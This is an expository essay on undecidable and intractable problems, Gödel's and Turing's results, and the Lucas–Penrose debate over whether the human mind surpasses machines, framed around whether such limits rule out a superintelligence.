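# Unsolvable problems for human intelligence, and what they imply for the standard of a superintelligence

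## The question and the terms it needs

Most definitions describe a superintelligence as a system that far exceeds the best humans across nearly all intellectual work. The singularity is a supposed point at which machine intelligence improves itself so fast, or gets so far ahead of ours, that human affairs change beyond prediction. Writers have argued about both ideas since the 1960s. Since 1936, mathematicians have been proving that some problems have no general method of solution, however fast a machine is and however long it runs. One might argue that a superintelligence may therefore be impossible, since some problems defeat every machine.

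### The argument and the usual reply

Stripped down, it goes like this:

1. A superintelligence must be able to answer every question.
2. There are questions that nothing can answer.
3. So there can be no superintelligence.

Anyone who accepts both premises has to accept the conclusion, whatever future hardware can do. Few people state the argument this bluntly, but similar ones are easy to find. The blogger James Laforte, in *Why Artificial Superintelligence May Be Fundamentally Impossible*, argues that a machine with finite computing power cannot give perfect results, and that anything less than perfect is only "supercharged general intelligence". The news and commentary site Mind Matters (2024) says the singularity will not happen, arguing that no AI system could improve its own ability to tell whether programs will ever stop. In the scholarly literature, Wiedermann (2012) argues that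 some problems grow in difficulty faster than any computer could keep up with, so even exponential growth in computing power would not reach superintelligence.

The usual reply is that people cannot answer every question either, and nobody concludes that people lack intelligence. This reply doesn't dispute the mathematics, only the demand for answers to everything. It works well against anyone who thinks intelligence requires omniscience, but less well against someone who says that ordinary intelligence may have gaps and *super*intelligence may not. That person still needs to give a reason, and the prefix alone is not one. The technology writer Kevin Kelly, who doubts the idea of superintelligence, lists on his blog The Technium the assumptions he thinks its believers make. Even the boldest promise on his list is that an exploding superintelligence could solve "most of our problems", not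 all of them.

The reply also depends on the factual claim that people fail to answer the questions that no machine can answer. If people could reliably answer any of these questions, machines would fall short of people on them, and the argument would apply again without requiring omniscience.

Each camp accuses the other of moving the goalposts, which means changing the criterion for success once someone has met it or is about to, without a reason independent of the result. Believers complain that nobody demanded omniscience until machines began to pass ordinary tests. Sceptics complain that believers promised something close to a god and will now settle for something that beats a professor. The underlying disagreement is about what to measure a system against. A relative standard measures it against people, while an absolute standard measures it against all possible questions or tasks,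 whatever people can do.

### A level and an event

Superintelligence is a level of ability, like grandmaster strength at chess, while the singularity is a process or event that would happen over time. Superintelligence could exist without a singularity, though a popular story links the two. In that story, a machine reaches superintelligence and designs a better machine, which designs a better one still, and the pace keeps rising.

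In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) expected superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years but thought a singularity, meaning runaway growth in machine intelligence, improbable. One of his reasons is arithmetic. Suppose a machine can improve itself forever, but each gain is half the size of the last. If it starts at 1 and first gains a half, it climbs to 1.5, then 1.75, then 1.875, and never passes 2. If the best human is at 1.2 on the same scale, the machine becomes superintelligent without a singularity. Another of his reasons is that some problems cannot be solved by any algorithm, though he does not think this rules out superhuman machines.

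### Algorithms, machines and proofs

An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions that a person could follow without using judgement, such as the steps of long division. In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing made this idea precise by imagining a simple machine that reads a tape one square at a time. At each step it can write or erase a symbol, or move one square left or right, and it may also change its internal state. Its current state and the symbol it is reading determine what it does next. With an unlimited tape, this is a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with fixed rules and unlimited memory.

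The Church–Turing thesis says that a Turing machine, simple as it is, can carry out every possible algorithm. Nearly everyone in the field accepts it, but nobody has proved it, because "every systematic method" is an informal idea and a proof needs exact ones. In *Solvable and Unsolvable Problems*, an article for lay readers, Turing (1954) makes a related claim about puzzles and admits that "propaganda is more appropriate to it than proof".

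He makes the related claim that any puzzle can be expressed as a row of counters and a list of permitted substitutions. In one of his examples, the counters are black (B) and white (W), and the rules are that WBW may become B and BW may become WBBW. You can turn WBW into WBBBW in three moves, by way of WWBBW and WWBWBBW. But you can't turn WBB into BW, because neither rule ever lowers the number of black counters. Solving a puzzle is enough to show that it can be solved, but failed attempts don't show that it can't be, so proving that requires an argument that covers every possible sequence of moves.

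A formal system is a puzzle of this kind with mathematics as its subject. The axioms are the starting rows, the rules of inference are the permitted moves, and a proof is a finite series of moves that ends in the statement you wanted to prove. A machine can check each move. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system containing a certain amount of arithmetic has statements that it can neither prove nor disprove (*Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Logicians often call those statements "undecidable", but the word has a different meaning for problems, so "independent of the system" is the safer phrase.

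### Questions and problems

The difference between a question and a problem matters in this subject, though the two words mean much the same in everyday English. A question is a single item with one answer, such as whether 91 is a prime number. A problem is an infinite family of questions together with the requirement that one method answer them all. An example is to determine, for any given whole number, whether it is prime. A problem is undecidable if no single algorithm gives the right answer in every case. The most famous undecidable problem is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Its undecidability goes back to Turing's work of 1936.

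A single yes/no question cannot be undecidable. Hendrickson (2019) explains why in the teaching notes *Undecidability and Decision Problems*. If one program prints "yes" and stops, and another prints "no" and stops, one of them gives the right answer. So an algorithm for the question exists, even if nobody knows which of the two it is. The same is true of any finite list of yes/no questions. Ten questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, and for each set there is a program that prints it. In Turing's example, a list of answers is enough for the apples in a basket, but you need a rule to cover all the apples anyone may ever offer you.

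A program that just prints "yes" has not found anything out, but the example shows that the mathematics is about whether a general method exists. Whether someone could come to know the answer to one particular question, with good reasons for it, is a separate matter. The philosopher Jack Copeland, introducing Turing's article, points out that mathematicians with enough time, inventiveness and patience might settle every counter puzzle, one after another, without ever having a procedure that settles them all.

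So the halting problem supports the argument less than people who use it tend to assume. Every algorithm gets some case of the halting problem wrong or never answers it, but that case can differ from one algorithm to the next, so it doesn't follow that any single case defeats them all. A mathematical question that nothing can answer would have to be absolutely unsolvable, meaning that even a mind with unlimited time and memory could never settle it, and logicians have no agreed example of one.

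### Six ways a question can resist an answer

Undecidability, one of six sources of trouble, is a property of families of questions. For example, no algorithm can determine, for every counter puzzle, whether it is possible. The other five sources are quite different from undecidability and from each other.

An **intractable** problem can be solved by some method, but the method takes too many steps to be practical. A travelling salesman wants to visit every city on a list once and get home within a fixed mileage. He could check every round trip, but there are 181,440 of them with 10 cities and about 60 million billion with 20. Cleverer methods need far fewer steps, but with every known method the number of steps still grows explosively in the worst case. *Computational Complexity Theory*, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that theorists usually call a problem feasible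 when the number of steps grows like a fixed power of the length of the input. For an input of length 100, a method that takes the cube of the length needs a million steps, while one that doubles its work with each extra symbol needs a 31-digit number of steps.

The travelling salesman's problem is also NP-hard. The article *Computational Complexity* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science starts with the example of a jigsaw, which may take a painstaking search to solve but only a look to check. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check in this way. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as everything in that class, because a fast method for it would give a fast method for all the others. Computer scientists conjecture, but have not proved, that no such method exists. The classification concerns worst cases, so a program that takes shortcuts may still do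 well on the cases that turn up in practice. Walsh makes the same point and adds that there are limits to how good such shortcuts can get.

Some questions depend on information that nobody can get. For example, there was once an exact answer to how many people stood in a certain Roman street at noon on some unrecorded day, but no trace of it remains. Walsh gives a more radical example. According to physics, nobody can know for certain when a radioactive atom will decay. Questions of this kind are the best support for the premise that some questions can't be answered by anyone or anything, and they don't rely on the results of Gödel or Turing. But it is hard to see why a machine's inability to answer them should count against it.

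**Cognitive closure.** Cognitive closure is the claim that the structure of a kind of mind puts some answers beyond its understanding. Walsh, adapting the science fiction author Vernor Vinge, remarks that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Whether any answers are beyond human understanding in this way is disputed. If some are, that gives the sceptic little support, because a mind built differently might understand them, which would be a reason to call it superintelligent.

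A question is **badly posed** if it is too vague to have a single right answer. Turing observed that there is no straightforward answer to what the best way of doing a puzzle is, because people differ in what they find easy. Asking for the solution with the fewest steps removes this difficulty. No increase in intelligence can give the vague version a single right answer.

A problem is **merely unsolved so far** if no one has solved it yet, and it is easy to mistake such a problem for an unsolvable one. In 1954 Turing discussed two open questions that were later settled in opposite ways. He knew of no systematic method for telling whether two knots are the same, and he thought the problem might well be unsolvable, but mathematicians later found a method. He also mentioned a report from Russia that the word problem for groups, a question about algebraic structures, was undecidable, and noted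 that no complete proof was available yet. Pyotr Novikov published one in 1955.

### Three human yardsticks

"People cannot do it either" is an incomplete sentence until someone says which people, and with what equipment. There are three answers in circulation.

"Human intelligence" can mean the intelligence of a single person. This is still vague, because the person could be average or the smartest human ever, a question Walsh raises about the singularity. It can also mean the intelligence of humanity with its tools, including libraries, computers, universities and everything earlier generations worked out. A third meaning is the intelligence of an idealised human, who reasons as people do but has unlimited time, memory and attention. Logicians often use this idealisation. *First Incompleteness Theorem*, a set of logic notes at MIT, says people can recognise a sentence as true if it follows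 in principle from others they recognise as true, even when the derivation is too complicated for anyone to carry out.

The sliding puzzle with fifteen numbered squares and one empty space shows the difference between what one person can work out and what humanity can. The puzzle has 20,922,789,888,000 arrangements. Someone who listed one per second, to see which can be reached from which, would need around 660,000 years. But Turing gives a rule that takes minutes to apply. The solver slides the empty space to where it should end up, then counts how many swaps of two squares would put everything else in place. The puzzle can be solved if the count is even, but not if it is odd. Most people would never discover this rule, but nearly anyone can use it. Much of what looks like one person's ability similarly depends on what other people have discovered.

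Factoring shows the difference between humanity and the idealised human. Some numbers of about 400 digits are easy to write down but, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is highly unlikely that anyone could factor them with all the computers and methods now available. The idealised human, who has unlimited time, can factor them by trying one divisor after another. Intractability is therefore no obstacle to the idealised human, but philosophers disagree about whether undecidability is.

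It is easy to misuse these standards, sometimes without noticing, by idealising only the human or only the machine, which makes the other look hopeless. The theorems about undecidable problems concern Turing machines with unlimited tape, so those machines should be compared with an idealised human. A real computer has finite memory and running costs, so it should be compared with a real person or research institute.

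## 1931 to 1950: what machines cannot decide, and Turing's reply that people may fail too

### Gödel's theorem and its conditions

The German mathematician David Hilbert was convinced that people could answer every precisely stated mathematical question. According to Sieg (2006), in *On mind & Turing's machines*, Gödel took this to mean that every mathematical statement has either a proof or a disproof. One might hope to deliver on Hilbert's conviction by writing down the right axioms and rules once and for all, and then searching for proofs. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem of 1931 shows that this can't work, even for statements about whole numbers. Suppose a formal system meets three conditions:

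1. It is consistent.
2. A machine could check whether any given series of lines is a proof in the system.
3. It contains the basic arithmetic of addition and multiplication.

Then the system neither proves nor disproves some statement about whole numbers. (Gödel's original proof assumed slightly more than consistency. J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936.)

The theorem fails if you drop any of the conditions. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so it is complete. Without the second condition, you could take every true statement about whole numbers as an axiom, and the system would be complete but useless, because nobody could tell which statements were axioms. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that arithmetic with addition but no multiplication has a complete system.

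Gödel gave every formula and every series of formulas a code number, so that a statement about proofs, such as "this series of formulas is a proof of that formula", becomes a statement about numbers, like "7 divides 35". He then built a statement, G, that amounts to "the system has no proof of G". If the system proved G, it could also prove that G has a proof, which contradicts G. A consistent system therefore has no proof of G, which is what G states, so G is true, and anyone who knows that the system is consistent can see this. (It takes more work to show that the system has no disproof of G either.) You can add G as a new axiom, but the same method then produces another such statement for the enlarged system.

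In 1931 nobody had an exact definition of what a machine could check. Gödel explained in 1933 that the rules of inference had to refer only to the form of the formulas, so that a machine, or a person who knew no mathematics, could apply them. Turing's 1936 work made this idea exact. A later lecture, *A Century of Controversy over the Foundations of Mathematics*, credits Turing with making explicit the computer that was only implicit in Gödel's paper.

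In a logic course at Notre Dame in 1939, Gödel used imaginary machines to explain the difference between listing and deciding. One machine had a crank that wrote down one logical truth with each turn, and every logical truth would appear sooner or later. If your formula appears, it is a logical truth. If it hasn't appeared after a million turns, you still can't tell, because it may come up on the next one. Gödel said that one could also build a typewriter that rings a bell whenever you type a logical truth, and only then, for the part of logic that deals only with words such as "and", "or" and "not". Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church had already proved such a typewriter impossible for full predicate logic, which adds "all", "some" and relations between things.

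### Why no program solves the halting problem

The halting problem is lopsided in the same way. If a program stops, you can find that out by running it, but if it runs forever, no amount of watching will establish this. The proof that no program solves the problem takes only a few steps:

1. Suppose there is a program, Decider, that takes the text of any program together with an input for it. Decider always finishes, and it correctly outputs either "stops" or "runs forever".
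2. Use Decider to write another program, Contrary. Contrary takes the text of a program and uses Decider to predict what that program does when its input is its own text.
3. If the prediction is "stops", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If the prediction is "runs forever", Contrary stops.
4. Run Contrary on the text of Contrary. If the prediction is "stops", it runs forever, and if the prediction is "runs forever", it stops. Decider is wrong either way.
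5. So a program that meets the description of Decider cannot exist.

A program can take its own text as input. A word-counting program, for example, can count the words in its own code. Contrary adds only a copying step and a loop to Decider, so anyone who had Decider could write Contrary. The proof doesn't depend on speed or memory, so it still holds on faster hardware.

Programmers do write programs that predict halting in many cases. If such a program never gives a wrong output, it can't output anything on its own version of Contrary, because either output would be wrong. Contrary then waits forever for a prediction, so the right answer is "runs forever". Someone who knows the program is never wrong can work this out, and so can answer a question the program cannot. But that person can also add the answer to the program as a special case. The result is a new program, which fails on its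 own new version of Contrary.

Many textbooks and popular accounts credit Turing with this result, and *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) quotes a number of them. The credit is roughly right, though Turing's original question was slightly different. In *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), he considered machines that print the digits of a number, and asked whether a given machine would print digits forever or get stuck. Later authors asked instead whether a machine stops. Turing's proof also works by applying a supposed decider to a machine built from that decider.

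The proof leaves open whether people can settle any given case by some other method. For example, a program could search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem by trying every combination of positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n greater than 2, and stopping if aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. While the theorem was unproved, nobody knew whether this program would ever stop, and running it wouldn't have helped. Andrew Wiles's proof, published in 1995, showed that it never stops, using mathematics that did not exist when Fermat made his claim in the 17th century.

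In 1936 Turing proved a limit on machines but left open the possibility that people could get past it one case at a time. He defined an infinite row of 0s and 1s that records, for each number in turn, whether it describes a machine that prints digits forever, and showed that no machine could print the row. Copeland (2008), in *The Mathematical Objection*, draws attention to Turing's remark that, as far as anyone knew, people might be able to calculate as many figures of the row as they liked, "but not by a uniform process". Every so often they would need "an essentially new method".

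### Never wrong, or never silent

No program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops or runs forever. One simple method is to run the given program and output "stops" if it stops. This is never wrong, but it gives no answer for programs that run forever. Another is to run the program for a million steps, then output "stops" if it has stopped and "runs forever" if it hasn't. This always gives an answer, but "runs forever" is sometimes false. Cleverer methods answer correctly in more cases, but never in all of them.

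Turing discussed this trade-off near the end of a lecture to the London Mathematical Society, which the Turing Archive's *AMT/B/1* dates to 20 February 1947. Most of the lecture concerned the Automatic Computing Engine, an electronic computer he was designing. The University of Auckland's timeline *Alan Turing* lists the lecture as the first public one to mention computer intelligence.

Turing considered the objection that a machine built to separate provable formulas from unprovable ones must sometimes fail to answer, while a mathematician would look for new methods of proof and should eventually reach a decision. He replied that the machine deserved "fair play". It could be made to give an occasional wrong answer instead of no answer. Mathematicians also blunder when they try new techniques, and we let them try again, but we would probably not give the machine another chance. He concluded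 that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent".

Taken literally, this goes too far. The theorems rule out a machine that is infallible and answers every question. They allow a machine to be infallible by giving no answer when it has no proof, and to be brilliant in the cases it does answer. Turing also said, with better support, that the theorems put no limit on the intelligence of a machine that makes no claim to infallibility.

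Permission to make mistakes is much more useful to a machine that can also correct them. A program that guesses by tossing a coin always answers, but nobody would call it intelligent. Now suppose a program has to determine whether another program ever stops. It can start by outputting "runs forever", then run the other program and change its output to "stops" if that program stops. Its final output is right in every case, and it changes its output at most once, but nobody has a general way to tell when an output is final. People often can't tell whether their own knowledge is final either, though mathematicians hope that theirs is.

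### Learning and new methods

Turing also asked in 1947 that machines be able to learn. He imagined a machine that could alter its own instructions until it worked in ways nobody had foreseen, like a pupil who had added a good deal to what the master taught. He compared a mathematician's long training to putting instructions into a machine. Since no one person adds very much to human knowledge, he thought it unfair to expect more of a machine.

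In *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory, Turing stated the objection with the explicit condition that no wrong results are tolerated. Under that condition, any given machine will sometimes give no answer, while human intelligence seems to find methods "of ever-increasing power". As Sieg describes, the report separates discipline, which is following rules, from initiative, Turing's name for whatever else intelligence requires. Turing wanted to discover what initiative was in people and copy it in machines. He also observed that people develop no intellectual power in isolation, and that the search for new techniques belongs to "the human community as a whole". This makes the objection look rather unfair, because it compares one machine with a fixed program to a mathematician who can draw on other mathematicians' discoveries.

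But learning alone does not get a machine past the theorem. A machine that learns by a fixed procedure and receives nothing from outside is, as a whole, still a single program with its own Contrary. Turing acknowledged in 1950 that learning changes relatively superficial rules, while the rules governing the machine's whole history stay the same. Gödel similarly told the logician Hao Wang that if a series of ever better machines follows a mechanical overall plan, one machine can do the work of them all.

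So any escape has to come from outside the procedure, such as from a teacher, the environment or chance. Turing wanted learning machines to include a random element, and Copeland guesses that Turing might have pointed to randomness as the source of anything uncomputable in a mind's growth.

An endless series of coin tosses would almost certainly produce a sequence that no program could print, but that does not make the sequence a list of right answers to any problem.

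### The 1950 reply, claim by claim

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and tries to tell which is which. Turing considered what he called "the mathematical objection", in which the interrogator tries to catch the machine out by describing some machine and asking whether that machine will ever answer "Yes" to any question. If the described machine is related to the one in the game in a certain way, much as Contrary is to Decider, the machine in the game will answer wrongly or not at all. According to the objection, this proves that machines have a disability that the human intellect does not share.

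Turing's reply takes up a single paragraph, but it contains four separate claims:

- Mathematicians have proved that any particular machine has limits.
- Nobody has proved that the human intellect is free of such limits; people have only asserted it.
- People often give wrong answers too.
- Someone who outwits one machine has not outwitted all machines.

The claim about what machines cannot answer is correct, provided it is limited to particular machines. Turing noted that a second machine may well answer a question that the first cannot.

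Turing was also right, in what he called the "short answer", that the limit had been proved for machines but people's exemption from it had only been asserted. This shifts the burden of proof to anyone who argues that machines cannot think because they have this limit, since they must support the premise that people do not have it. But the short answer does not prove that people are limited. To prove that, someone would have to show that a single Turing machine could match everything an idealised mathematician could ever prove, or find a question that no such mathematician could ever settle, and Turing did neither.

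No real person can answer every halting question, because some programs are too long for anyone to read in a lifetime. The reply that "people cannot do it either" therefore holds for real people without needing a theorem, but it is a conjecture when the person is idealised.

An objector can grant that people make mistakes but deny that this shows a permanent limit. A mathematician may find today's mistake tomorrow, whereas a machine with a fixed program will get its critical question wrong every time. Turing distinguished "errors of functioning", where a machine breaks down, from "errors of conclusion", where a machine in perfect order produces a false statement. The theorem concerns errors of conclusion, and many human mistakes look more like breakdowns. In a lecture of about 1951 he made a better case, calling the danger of mistakes an "unavoidable corollary" of a mathematician's power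 to hit upon new methods. If so, we can't assume an ideal mathematician who makes no mistakes but is still as inventive. This is a plausible observation about how mathematicians work, though nobody has proved it.

The recipe for turning Decider into Contrary is routine, and a program could follow it. The hard part of outwitting a machine is knowing that it never gives a wrong answer, since without that knowledge you can conclude nothing from its failure to answer. The objector may reply that a person need only beat whichever machine someone claims is equivalent to the human mind, not every machine at once. That is a good answer if people can do this for every machine they meet, but the objector has still not proved that they can.

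### What Turing believed about people

Several scholars think Turing leaned against the view that people are limited as machines are. Piccinini (2003), in *Alan Turing and the Mathematical Objection*, reads him as holding that there was no upper bound on the mathematical truths that intelligent people could prove. On this reading, Turing accepted the objection's claim about people and expected machines to catch up by discovering new rules of their own.

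Copeland also finds in Turing a cautious version of Hilbert's optimism. His evidence includes the lecture of about 1951, in which Turing said that any theorem-proving machine would fail in some cases where "a mathematician would be able to" give an answer. This means only that for each machine, some mathematician can answer a question the machine misses, and an improved machine could answer it too. Turing could believe this without believing that mathematicians could answer everything.

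Copeland uses what he calls the multi-machine picture to explain how Turing could have believed both that people outgrow every fixed machine and that machines can think. Around 1940 Turing wrote to the mathematician Max Newman that one could imagine different machines allowing different sets of proofs, and choose among the machines. Copeland extends this idea to the mind. In his picture, a mind is equivalent to some Turing machine at each stage of its development, but to different machines at different stages. A proof that the mind is not identical to machine T then shows only that the mind has moved on from T or has not yet reached it. Gödel's point about the overall plan also applies here, because if a program could generate the whole series of stages, one machine would cover them all. Copeland leaves open whether a program could do this.

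Scholars also disagree about whether Turing changed his mind. His biographer Andrew Hodges suggests that before the war Turing was open to the idea that intuition goes beyond what machines can compute, and that he dropped it around 1941, impressed by what machines had achieved in codebreaking. Copeland replies that no text supports this. He cites Peter Hilton, who worked with Turing at the time and said that if Turing's thinking was changing so dramatically, "he concealed the fact very effectively". Goncalves (2020) reads Turing as believing that the mind-brain really was mechanical and intending to build a digital replica of it.

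The conference abstract *The mathematical objection to artificial (machine) intelligence* (2025) notes that machines could be intelligent even if some people surpassed them at mathematics. It argues that Turing still took the objection very seriously because it forced him to give up at least one of his core claims about machine intelligence. It also argues that the machine he had in mind for the game was enhanced, not static.

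In a 1972 note, Gödel accused Turing of overlooking how the mind develops. He read Turing's 1936 paper as arguing that mental procedures cannot go beyond mechanical ones, and objected that the mind is "not static, but constantly developing". Sieg replies that Turing never argued for that conclusion. The 1936 paper analysed a person calculating by fixed rules, which requires no growth in understanding, and Turing's later work on learning tried to capture the development that Gödel found missing. Sieg thinks their deeper disagreement was about the nature of machines. Gödel had argued in 1951 that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some mathematical questions are absolutely unsolvable. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose later tried to prove that the mind does surpass every such machine.

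## 1951 to 2018: whether the human mind escapes the limits of machines

### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel set out his argument in a lecture in 1951. Peter Koellner of Harvard restates it using three sets of mathematical statements, in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (2018):

- F is everything that some formal system proves. For each formal system there is a machine that would print its theorems one after another, so F is also everything that some machine would eventually print.
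- K is everything that an idealised human could prove.
- T is everything that is true.

Everyone in the debate assumes that K contains only truths, since a faulty proof is not a proof. The dispute is about how K compares with the other two. Gödel's argument goes like this:

1. Suppose some formal system matches the idealised human, so that F and K are the same set.
2. Everything in K is true, so the system proves only truths, and is therefore consistent.
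3. By the incompleteness theorem, there is a true statement that the system does not prove. It doesn't disprove the statement either, because it proves only truths.
4. F and K are the same, so the idealised human can't prove or disprove the statement either. Whether it is true is an absolutely unsolvable question.

So either the idealised human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", as Gödel put it, or some problems about equations in whole numbers are absolutely unsolvable. He called this claim, known as Gödel's disjunction, a "mathematically established fact", and noted that both halves could be true.

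Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that no mathematical question is absolutely unsolvable, but he didn't think he had proved either claim. He expected a proof that the mind is not a machine once someone resolved the paradoxes about concepts that apply to themselves, such as truth.

He also thought that materialism was in trouble either way. If no machine matches the mind, then the mind is more than the brain, which he took to be a finite machine made of neurons. If there are absolutely unsolvable questions, then mathematics is not a human invention, because a creator knows everything about what he creates. (That last step is weak. Programmers create programs all the time without knowing whether they will ever stop.)

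Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, also from 1931, does not establish that the mind surpasses every machine. It shows that no consistent system of the relevant kind can prove its own consistency. If you can see that a system's axioms are correct, you can also see that the system is consistent, which it can't prove itself. But this only works for systems whose correctness you can see. Some formal system might match the idealised human exactly, as long as the idealised human could never be mathematically certain that everything the system proves is true. Gödel pointed out that such a mind would be a machine unable to understand its own workings, and that it might mistake this inability for a lack of limits.

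### Lucas's argument and the gap in it

Lucas thought he could do without the "either... or". His argument, published in 1961, is short:

1. Take any machine that is consistent and can do simple arithmetic.
2. There is a statement, its Gödel sentence, that the machine cannot produce as true.
3. We can see that the statement is true.
4. So the machine is not equivalent to the human mind.
5. This works for any machine, so the mind is not a machine.

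The problem is premise 3. Gödel's theorem shows that *if* the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. Stern points out in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox* that the system can prove this conditional too. To outdo the machine, a person must know that the Gödel sentence is true, which requires knowing that the system is consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960, before Lucas's paper appeared, against a similar argument by Ernest Nagel and James Newman. Paul Benacerraf criticised Lucas's argument in 1967 and raised the possibility that a mind could be a machine without being able to find out which one.

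Knowing whether a system is consistent can be extremely hard. Koellner gives the example of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture, added as an axiom. This system is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true. So anyone who could always tell whether a system is consistent could settle the Riemann hypothesis. They could also tell, for every program, whether it runs forever, which no machine can do. Lucas might reply that an idealised human could do all this, even if he couldn't. He may be right, but this reply assumes that the idealised human surpasses every machine, which is what he set out to prove.

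Lucas said that nothing stops us from stepping outside a system and arguing informally that it is consistent. Raatikainen, in *Remarks on the Gödelian Anti-Mechanist Arguments*, replies that someone who thinks the mind is a machine can accept these informal arguments if they fall short of mathematical certainty. If they are mathematically certain, Raatikainen argues, then Lucas is claiming that people have proofs which nobody could formalise even in principle, and Gödel's theorems give no reason to believe that.

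Raatikainen also objects that Lucas and his allies shift between several claims. They say that the mind can beat any consistent system, but when challenged they defend the much weaker claim that nobody can identify a particular system and know with mathematical certainty both that it is consistent and that it matches their own mind. The weaker claim is true, and Gödel already knew it. Even so, someone could have good empirical evidence that a certain system matches the human mind, or general reasons to think that some system does, without knowing which.

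### Penrose's new argument

Penrose revived Lucas's argument in 1989 in *The Emperor's New Mind* and drew much broader conclusions from it than Lucas had. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, he argued that consciousness must arise from quantum processes. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), he gave a new argument that doesn't require anyone to check whether a system is consistent.

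The philosopher David Chalmers, reviewing the book in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, set out the easy case. If we know that our reasoning is sound, and we know that system F captures it, then we know that F is sound, and Gödel's theorem does the rest. The obvious way out is to deny that we could know which system captures our reasoning. Penrose's new argument tries to close off this exit by merely *supposing* that F is the one. In Stern's reconstruction it goes roughly as follows, with the mathematician speaking:

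1. Suppose I am F, meaning that F proves exactly what I can prove. Everything I can prove is true, so everything F proves is true.
2. Let F′ be F with "I am F" added as an axiom. On my supposition the new axiom is true, so everything F′ proves is true as well.
3. So the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, and F′ does not prove it.
4. I have now proved that if I am F, the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
5. If I am F, then F can prove this too. But F′ has "I am F" as an axiom, so F′ proves its own Gödel sentence, which contradicts step 3.
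6. So I am not F. And F could have been any system.

This argument is much cleverer than Lucas's. It relies on two principles about what an idealised human can prove. One is that whatever he can prove is true. The other is that once a statement has a proof, he can also prove that it is provable. John Myhill and Richard Montague showed in the 1960s that these principles are inconsistent with each other, though both look harmless. The contradiction arises from the sentence "No idealised human can prove this sentence". If an idealised human could prove it, it would be true, which would mean he couldn't prove it. So he can't prove it. But this reasoning is itself a proof of the sentence, so he can. Chalmers noticed the problem in 1995. Contradictory principles imply every statement, including that the mind is a machine, so the argument can't establish that it isn't one.

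To keep his principles and avoid the paradox, Penrose therefore needs a theory of truth in which "true" can apply to statements about truth without contradiction. The standard theory prevents contradictions by applying "true" only to statements that don't contain the word. That rules out "This sentence is false", but it also rules out Penrose's argument, because he needs to say that everything F′ proves is true, and F′ proves statements about what he can prove and about what is true. Stern looked for a theory that would allow a straightforward version of the argument and concluded that there is none. He did find a theory in which Penrose's general strategy works, but only because of a feature that he calls pathological.

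### Koellner's results

Koellner writes down everything the two sides assume and then asks what follows. For Lucas's argument, and Penrose's early version of it, he uses a system called EAT, which contains the usual axioms of arithmetic, the standard theory of truth, and some assumptions about an idealised human. This human knows every truth of pure logic, although most of these have more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe, and he draws every conclusion that follows from what he knows. He proves only truths, and if he can prove something, he can prove that he can prove it. These assumptions are very generous to Lucas and Penrose, because the more the idealised human can do, the easier it should be to show that he surpasses every machine.

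The logician William Reinhardt proved Gödel's disjunction in this system, so Gödel's "mathematically established fact" does follow from assumptions that his opponents would accept. But the claim that the mind is a machine comes in three strengths, and only the strongest conflicts with EAT:

| Claim | Consistent with EAT? |
|---|---|
| Some machine matches the idealised human | Yes (Reinhardt) |
| The idealised human knows that some machine matches him | Yes (Carlson) |
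| There is a particular machine that the idealised human knows to match him | No (Reinhardt) |

You can add "some machine matches the idealised human" to EAT without contradiction, so EAT contains no proof that it is false. Lucas needed such a proof, and Koellner can find no assumption in Lucas or the early Penrose that EAT leaves out. Timothy Carlson's 2000 result is more surprising, because it allows an idealised human to know that he is a Turing machine, but not which one. Koellner suspects that some people missed this distinction, which is the same as the difference between knowing that someone at the party took your coat and knowing who took it.

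EAT can't handle Penrose's new argument because it uses the standard theory of truth. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, instead uses DTK, a system that extends a theory of truth by the logician Solomon Feferman. Corradini and Galvan (2024), in *A Note on Gödel’s First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System*, explain that DTK avoids the paradoxes by separating determinate statements, which can be true or false, from the rest. All statements of arithmetic are determinate, but the paradoxical sentences are not. In DTK, you can conclude from a proof of a statement that it is true, or that it is humanly knowable, only if the statement is determinate.

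Koellner's abstract lists five results:

- Gödel's disjunction is provable in DTK.
- Penrose's new argument is invalid in DTK.
- DTK can neither prove nor refute either half of the disjunction.
- This remains so when one strengthens the principles about what the idealised human can prove.
- There are reasons to think that no plausible change to the theory of truth would help.

Gödel hoped that resolving the paradoxes would lead to a proof that the mind is not a machine, but this way of resolving them gives no such proof. The last of the five results is more cautious than the others, and someone may still find a theory of truth that does.

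Corradini and Galvan (2021), in *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System*, disagree with part of this. Koellner had found two bad steps in Penrose's argument, each applying a rule to an indeterminate statement. Corradini and Galvan reply that if "I am F" concerns only arithmetic, the statements become determinate and the steps are fine. The argument then reaches only a weaker conclusion, that if some formal system matches the idealised human on arithmetic, he knows at least one statement outside pure arithmetic that the system can't prove.

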